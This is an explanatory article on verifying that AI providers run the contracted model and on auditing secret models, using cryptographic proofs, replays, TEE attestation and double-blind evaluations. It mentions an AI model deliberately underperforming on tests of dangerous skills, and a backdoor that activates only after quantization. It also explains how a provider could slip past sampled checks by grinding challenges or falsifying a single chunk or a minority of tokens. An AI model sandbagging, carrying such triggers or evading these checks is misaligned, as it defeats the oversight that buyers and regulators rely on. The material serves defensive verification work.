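A replay requires the weights and the full prompt, and the customer of a closed model has neither. The provider can instead produce a cryptographic proof, a file showing that a computation with committed weights gave a certain output, which the customer can check without the weights. Proving every step is slow. *DiFR* cites a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which comes to about 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens.

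Two systems from autumn 2026 prove only a random sample of the work. In the first, by Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, the provider does the following:

1. It converts the weights to integers and commits to them, once for each model.
2. It runs the request and divides the computation into chunks, 163 of them for Llama-2-70B.
3. It commits to the values that pass from each chunk to the next, which "seals" the run.
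4. A random challenge selects some of the chunks.
5. It proves the selected chunks, and always the first and last ones, which connect the run to the prompt and the answer.

The challenge has to come from someone other than the provider, after step 3. If the provider derives the challenge from its own commitments, it can keep changing a false value slightly until the sample misses the bad chunks. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

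For Llama-2-70B, the researchers proved the two end chunks and three random ones out of the other 161. If one of those 161 is false, the chance of catching it is 3/161, or 1.9%. A provider that quantized the whole model would almost certainly be caught, because nearly every chunk would be false. But a provider that wanted to alter a summary could falsify the values at a single point near the end of the computation. That would make only one or two chunks false, and the sample would catch them less than 4% of the time.

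The run took 13.9 hours on a large CPU server for a text of at most eight tokens. The integer computation took nearly all of that time, and sealing and proving took 21 minutes. Smaller models are faster, and several requests can share a proof. For the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, one proof covered twelve short requests in about three minutes, but all twelve depend on the same random sample.

The hospital's contract is for a bf16 model, but the proof covers the integer version. On TinyLlama, the two versions ranked the same next token first at about 85% of positions. In a test with 16 short prompts, their eight-token continuations matched in full 31% of the time. An honest bf16 server would therefore often produce a summary it couldn't prove. Lim and Yong add that a later proof of the integer run isn't evidence that an earlier bf16 run took place. Both work for TrueOpen, which plans to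 use the protocol commercially.

Song's FlashProve-Next is designed to prove the computation the server actually performed. The provider publishes a commitment to its deployed weights, in their own number format, and to its hidden prompts and sampling rule. While the model runs, the server records the inputs and outputs of its operations, and a separate program builds the proof afterwards. For each sampled operation, the proof recomputes one step from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output matches the result to within that operation's rounding error.

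By default, the proof makes 105 random checks in each of three pools: computation on the input, computation on the generated text, and the choice of tokens. If half of a pool is bad, one check misses the problem with probability 1/2, and all 105 miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts to cheat would succeed with a probability of only about 2⁻⁴¹.

The guarantee doesn't cover cheating on less than half of the tokens, so a provider could take just under half of the tokens in every answer from a cheaper model and always pass. Lowering the limit to 10% would require 2,073 checks instead of 315 and multiply the proving work by about 6.6. Song argues that realistic cheats, such as quantizing everything, affect far more than half of the tokens. That is probably true of cheating to save money, but the guarantee wouldn't protect a hospital that worries about one altered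 dosage.

| | Lim and Yong | Song |
|---|---|---|
| Number format proved | Integers | The server's own, such as bf16 |
| Checks | 5 of 163 chunks | 315, or 153 if the challenge comes from outside |
| Largest model with those checks | Llama-2-70B | Qwen3-0.6B |
| Time | 13.9 hours on a CPU server | 450 seconds on one GPU, with 153 checks |
| Proof size | 4.3 MiB | 8 MiB |

The model in the last column is less than a hundredth the size of the hospital's. Song also ran the prover with only six checks on Qwen3-4B, and proved one part of the statement for a 30-billion-parameter model with public weights.

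The proof shows that the provider has a record of a computation that fits the model and the answer, but it doesn't show which machine did the computation or when. Song accepts this, because producing such a record afterwards takes at least as much computation as honest inference. The rounding limits are another weakness. Lim and Yong cite a mathematical construction in which small permitted errors in each layer add up to control the final result, so an answer can pass every check and still be wrong.

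### Compared with a hardware report

| Method | What the hospital has to trust | Cost | Can the weights stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware report | The chip vendor and whoever can open the server | A few per cent of throughput with a modified engine | Yes |
| Exact rerun | Its own copy of the model and software | A slower engine for the provider, plus the reruns | No |
| Token-DiFR | Its own copy, and a threshold it set beforehand | Replays of a sample | No |
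| Activation-DiFR | The same | Replays of a sample, and up to a few bytes per token | No |
| Lim and Yong's proof | The proof system, its setup and the integer version of the model | Hours for a 70-billion-parameter model | The hospital doesn't receive them, but the proof may leak information |
| Song's proof | The proof system and the published rounding limits | Minutes for a 0.6-billion-parameter model | Yes by design, though the proof of secrecy for the fastest version is unfinished |

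Unlike a hardware report, recomputation does not protect the patient notes. A provider could run the right model at the right precision, copy every note to its own disk and pass every replay. A replay would still catch a provider that forged its hardware reports and served a 4-bit copy of the model, whichever chip it had broken to forge them.

Whoever does the replay also sees the notes. Wang and colleagues use a network of independent computers that check one another's answers, and assume that most of them are honest. That is unsuitable for medical records, so the hospital should run the reference copy itself or on a machine whose evidence it has checked. If the model is secret, the developer could release the weights to an attested machine that the provider doesn't control, and the hospital could send its replays there. The hospital would then have to trust a chip vendor again, but not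 the provider's servers.

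## Choosing the evidence for the job

A hardware report limits who can read the patient notes, and a replay tests whether the contracted model wrote the summaries. Neither can replace the other, so a buyer has to decide what it most needs to know before asking a provider for evidence. The table covers each kind of evidence separately.

| Evidence | Strongest claim alone | Who must be trusted | What defeats it | Who can check it |
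|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights digest | These are the exact files | Nobody, if the checker hashes the files | A reference digest taken from an altered file | Anyone with the files |
| Reproducible build | This program came from this source | Whoever did the rebuild, and the compiler | A malicious compiler, or a closed component that nobody can read | Anyone with the source and the pinned inputs |
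| Attested build | The same | The build machine's chip vendor and the builder's code | A stolen signing key, or a build script that takes over the builder | Anyone with the record and the builder's measurement, even if the source is secret |
| Hardware report | This software started on genuine hardware | The chip vendor, and whoever can open the server | A stolen key, flawed firmware, or a hole in the measured software | Anyone with the report and a reference value |
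| Recomputation | The model would have written this text from this input | The checker's own copy of the model | The wrong reference software, or cheating too rare for the sample to show | Only someone with the weights and the full prompt |

ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concluded in October 2025 that confidential computing can't secure an entire system on its own. It advised users to adopt the technology only where the expected benefit exceeds the development cost.

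### A paid service running public weights

The job is easiest when the weights are public, because the customer can hash the files and run the model. For example, a shop that pays a provider to translate product descriptions has no secrets to protect, so it can put the weights digest in the contract, replay a sample of the translations and do without TEEs. The shop then doesn't have to trust a chip vendor, and it could easily catch a provider that always used a 4-bit copy.

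The hospital also needs the hardware report, because nothing else in the table limits who reads the notes, and it needs a rebuild or an attested build to interpret the report's measurement. A sound report on every connection also rules out the occasional cheating that a sample of replays can miss. The hospital should still replay some summaries, because a replay can catch a 4-bit copy behind a forged report.

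If the provider can't offer a TEE, more replays won't make up for it. The hospital would do better to find another provider or run the model itself.

### A safety benchmark on secret weights

Suppose the hospital is considering a developer's secret medical model and wants to know how often it gives dangerous advice. The developer won't share the weights with an outside evaluator who has suitable test questions. The evaluator won't share the questions because the developer might train on them, perhaps by accident. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.

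*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a design that lets both sides keep their secrets. (Imamura's *Attestable Audit* is a separate, later proposal.) In each of the design's three protocols, a TEE boots from a public image, and the parties encrypt their secrets to a key covered by the TEE's attestation.

1. Preparation is optional. The developer uploads the full model, *M*. The TEE quantizes it into a smaller copy, *M*q, returns the copy to the developer and publishes an attestation with the digests of both.
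2. For the audit, the developer uploads the model, and the evaluator uploads the test code and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and releases one aggregated result, *R*. It publishes an attestation that ties *R* to the digests of the model and the test.
3. For inference, a new TEE fetches those attestations from a transparency log and shuts down if the developer loads a model with a different digest. A user who sends an encrypted prompt gets back an answer and an attestation that covers the model's digest, the prompt, the answer and *R*.

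Engineers who implement the audit should follow the paper's description rather than its pseudocode, which omits *R* from the attested data. Without *R* in that data, someone could publish a better score than the real one next to a genuine attestation.

The preparation protocol ties an official small copy to the full model but doesn't show that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues would let a developer serve *M* to users based on an audit of *M*q, which they treat as a valid approximation. That is risky because a model can behave differently after quantization. Sharif cites an attack, with a success rate of 88.7%, in which a model looks harmless at full precision and misbehaves only once quantized. Nothing obvious prevents a developer from building a model that looks harmless when quantized and misbehaves at full precision, so a hospital that will use the full model should ask for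 a test of the full model.

### What the prototype cost, and what GPUs have changed

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which run the model on the CPU. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 4 bits and sent it 500 prompts each from MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test), XSum (a short-summary test) and ToxicChat (a test for toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on ordinary CPU servers and a 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

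| | Enclave, 4 cores | Plain CPU, 4 cores | Plain CPU, 8 cores | Plain GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 4-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity to the reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
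| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper's introduction gives the enclave's cost as 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. The first figure is right (5.80 / 2.61), but the second compares the plain CPU, rather than the enclave, with the GPU (2.61 / 0.12). Based on the paper's table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU (5.80 / 0.12).

Most of that cost comes from the CPU, not the protection. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only 10% slower than the plain server. Its price per token was double the plain server's because the enclave needs a larger machine, which reserves some cores for the host. At the enclave's speed, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours, compared with eight minutes on the GPU.

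The enclave doesn't seem to have affected the scores. With 500 questions, chance moves an accuracy near 50% by about two points either way, so the differences between the three 4-bit columns mean little. The GPU's 7.5-point lead over the enclave is harder to explain by chance. Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to higher precision and a different context size.

They expected a version on GPUs with a confidential mode to have an overhead as small as fivefold. Later results show much smaller overheads. On an Intel TDX machine with an H100, Chantasantitam and colleagues ran all of MMLU on Llama-3.1-8B in 7.93 minutes with measurement and attestation, and in 7.73 minutes without. Quantizing the model took 813 seconds with an attestation and 774 without, and hashing accounted for most of the difference. Neither comparison includes the overhead of confidential mode itself, which is a few per cent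 with a suitable engine.

Model size has also become less of an obstacle. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a hardware limit. Asad and Grunseid have since run one model across eight GPUs in confidential mode. The 48-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to the overhead of an audit in late 2026.

### Faithful runs of weak tests

The most serious objection to attested benchmarks is that an attestation can show which test ran on which model and what the score was, but the test may still be bad. The prototype is an example, since Schnabl and colleagues report that 1.78% of the ToxicChat prompts are jailbreak attempts, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In a run of 500 prompts, that is about nine. The enclave's 2.4% toxicity rate may be genuine, but the hospital would still know very little about how the model holds up against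 someone trying to break it.

In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions beforehand, so the quality of the test depends on them. The public sees a digest and a score. The attestation also can't reveal whether a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills, a problem that Schnabl and colleagues mention.

#### Looking inside the model

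Evaluators can test a model better if they see more than its answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators need access to a model's internals to find hidden risks. Tlaie's organisation, the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, tried this with Tinfoil in a trial published in June 2026. They ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in confidential mode on eight H200 GPUs. An open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, vllm-lens, copied the activations while the model ran.

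*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), Tinfoil's account of the trial, puts the overhead of confidential mode at 33% to 38%, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary inference. The tool's hooks are small pieces of Python that run only if the inference engine sends the GPU every command separately instead of replaying a recording, which is slow in confidential mode. Overhead was already 33.1% with recording switched off and no hooks, so the hooks add a few points at most.

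The percentages don't include the larger slowdown from switching the recording off, which lengthened a run without any protection from 0.445 to 1.589 seconds in the same timings. Looking inside the model therefore slows an evaluator far more than doing it confidentially does. The engine could probably keep recording every layer that has no hooks, but Tinfoil and Pour Demain have left that for later.

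The trial comes closest to answering the objection because it allows a better kind of test on weights the evaluator never receives. But the published results are about speed and come from the company that sells the platform. They don't show that the hooks found anything ordinary questions would have missed.

#### Keeping the questions secret

Secrecy can also improve a test, because a model can't have been trained on questions that its developer has never seen. Google DeepMind announced a pilot based on this principle in August 2026. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that MLCommons, an industry group, had kept in reserve and no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts on harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class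 AI model*, a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only public material.

Each side also wanted to keep some of its code private. The plan was to let a party black out parts of its code if those parts called only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the TEE. Google's inference code depended on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so nobody outside the company could inspect all of it, which AVERI knew and accepted.

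Trask and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses. Outsiders can't reproduce the builds of the machine's operating system because the builds take private signing keys as inputs, and Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. That claim is believable for accidental exposure, such as prompts ending up in a log and later in training data, but much weaker if Google wanted to look, because the company owned the model, ran the cloud and checked the evidence.

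#### Attesting a property of secret software

Imamura's proposal from October 2026 could help with code that nobody outside may read. It belongs to a line of work called property-based attestation, which goes back to 2004. The aim is to show that a running program has some property, such as containing no backdoor, where an ordinary report shows only its digest. Imamura joins the certificate from an attested build to a second one from an audit, which public software also carries out inside a TEE:

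build certificate = (*h*(source), *h*(build settings), *m*)

audit certificate = (*h*(source), *h*(build settings), *h*(private extras), audit settings, verdict)

Here *h* is a digest and *m* the measurement of the finished program. The private extras might be a mathematical proof that the audit tool checks. The verifier compares *m* with the measurement in the live machine's report and confirms that the first two digests match in both certificates. It can then conclude, without seeing the source or the program, that the running program came from source code that received this verdict. Secret weights need only the audit certificate, because there is nothing to build.

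Such an audit of Google's hidden functions might check that they never open a network connection. That is still some way off. Imamura's small prototype runs only a syntax check and Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes, and doesn't link the audit certificate to a build or a running service.

The certificates don't need a nonce, because they record a finished computation rather than the present state of a machine. But if the chip vendor revokes the firmware that signed a certificate, the developer has to run the audit again. A buyer should expect this to happen, because researchers have often found ways to forge reports since 2025.

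Imamura concedes the objection outright and takes the quality of the audit tools as given. The meaning of a verdict depends on the tool. A proof checker can establish a theorem under stated assumptions, while a clean run of a fuzzer, which feeds a program random inputs, shows only that no failure turned up in the time allowed.

#### What the hospital should ask for

The objection is right, so the hospital should choose the test first, but it should still require the attestation. It should pick an evaluator that the developer doesn't pay, agree on enough questions about the risks it cares about, and insist that the test use the exact version and precision it will use. If only the evaluator holds the questions, the developer can't run the test without the evaluator knowing, which makes it harder to run many tests and publish the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a leading lab that tried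 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. The attestation then ties the score to the model that the hospital will use.

### A training run

A digest of the final weights identifies the trained model but doesn't show what data or computing power went into training it. If a developer says that its medical model was never trained on patient records, or that training stayed below a legal limit on computing power, the digest can't be used to check either claim.

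Signing a claim does little to prove it. Under Sharif's format, a developer hashes every training document, builds a tree from the hashes and signs the root. The developer can later prove that a given document was in the collection, but the format can't show that the developer trained on that collection, or that it trained on nothing else. Other fields, such as one stating that every document is licensed, rest on the developer's word.

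#### Training inside a TEE

A TEE can do better if the training itself runs inside it. *Laminator* (2024) introduced this approach, and Chantasantitam and colleagues extended it to language models on GPUs. The attestation covers digests of the model's design, the training data, the settings, the tokenizer and the finished weights. The difficulty is the data, which is often too large for protected memory and which training programs read in random order. An ordinary chain of hashes would give a different result for each order. The researchers therefore multiply the hashes:

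*D* = *h*(record₁ ‖ 1) × *h*(record₂ ‖ 2) × … (modulo a large prime)

The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, so anyone with the same data gets the same *D*. The number beside each record prevents the host from supplying record 7 when the program asked for record 12.

Training the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on a large collection of books took 425 minutes with this check and 401 without it. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B took 262 minutes instead of 258. A developer that adapts an existing model on one GPU could therefore offer this evidence now with little extra training time, but it would cover only that last stage of training. *Atlas* (2025) describes a way to link the stages by including in each attestation the digest of the one before, but that works only if the base model's developer took part. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work,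 so the check can't yet be used for most large models.

#### Recording and replaying the steps

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, get by without a TEE. Their software records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every training step, along with hashes of the data, in a chain that nobody can edit unnoticed. It also picks steps at random, about 1% of them, and repeats them to see whether the result matches. If each step has a 1% chance of being checked and *k* steps were false, the chance of catching at least one is

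1 − 0.99ᵏ

which comes to 1% for one false step and 95% for 300. In tests, the method caught nearly every attack large enough to plant harmful behaviour. On a model of 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long.

Someone who has only the certificate and the final weights can check whether a given text was in the training data. An evaluator could use this to look for its own test questions, although a reworded question won't match the hash. The weak point is the program that signs the record, which runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma scrambled its code and have to assume that this stops the trainer from altering it. Running the program in a TEE would be safer, but would require trusting the chip vendor.

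Mathematical proofs of every step would need neither assumption, but they are still too slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per step for a model with 10 million parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a kind of proof that needs less computation, and the amount doesn't grow with the number of steps. Buyers should read these proofs with care. The "proof of training" in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) shows that a secret model reaches a claimed score on sequences an auditor chose, which is a benchmark result and gives no information about the data or computing power used in training.

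#### Counting the computing power

Methods for proving how much computing power a developer used are mostly still proposals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor for each AI chip that would count the chip's operations and send a signed receipt with every intermediate result. Adding up the receipts would give the total computation used to produce a set of weights. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a developer could still cheat by presenting results from an earlier run as outside data, so the count has to include whatever enters the system.

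Inspectors could also account for what a data centre's chips were doing and check whether enough capacity remains for a hidden run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as feasible within a year but warns that even an honest operator's declared total may not match the computation the chips performed. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations might have used 1.5 × 10²⁵.

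A developer can attest one run and keep quiet about another, a problem that both approaches try to address because attestation can't solve it by itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats hidden certificates as a separate thing to check for. A government with physical access to its own chips is also a far stronger opponent than the hospital's provider. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that the gap between today's commercial attestation and evidence that could withstand such an opponent is substantial but narrowing. For a large training run in late 2026, a regulator still has to start from the developer's own records.
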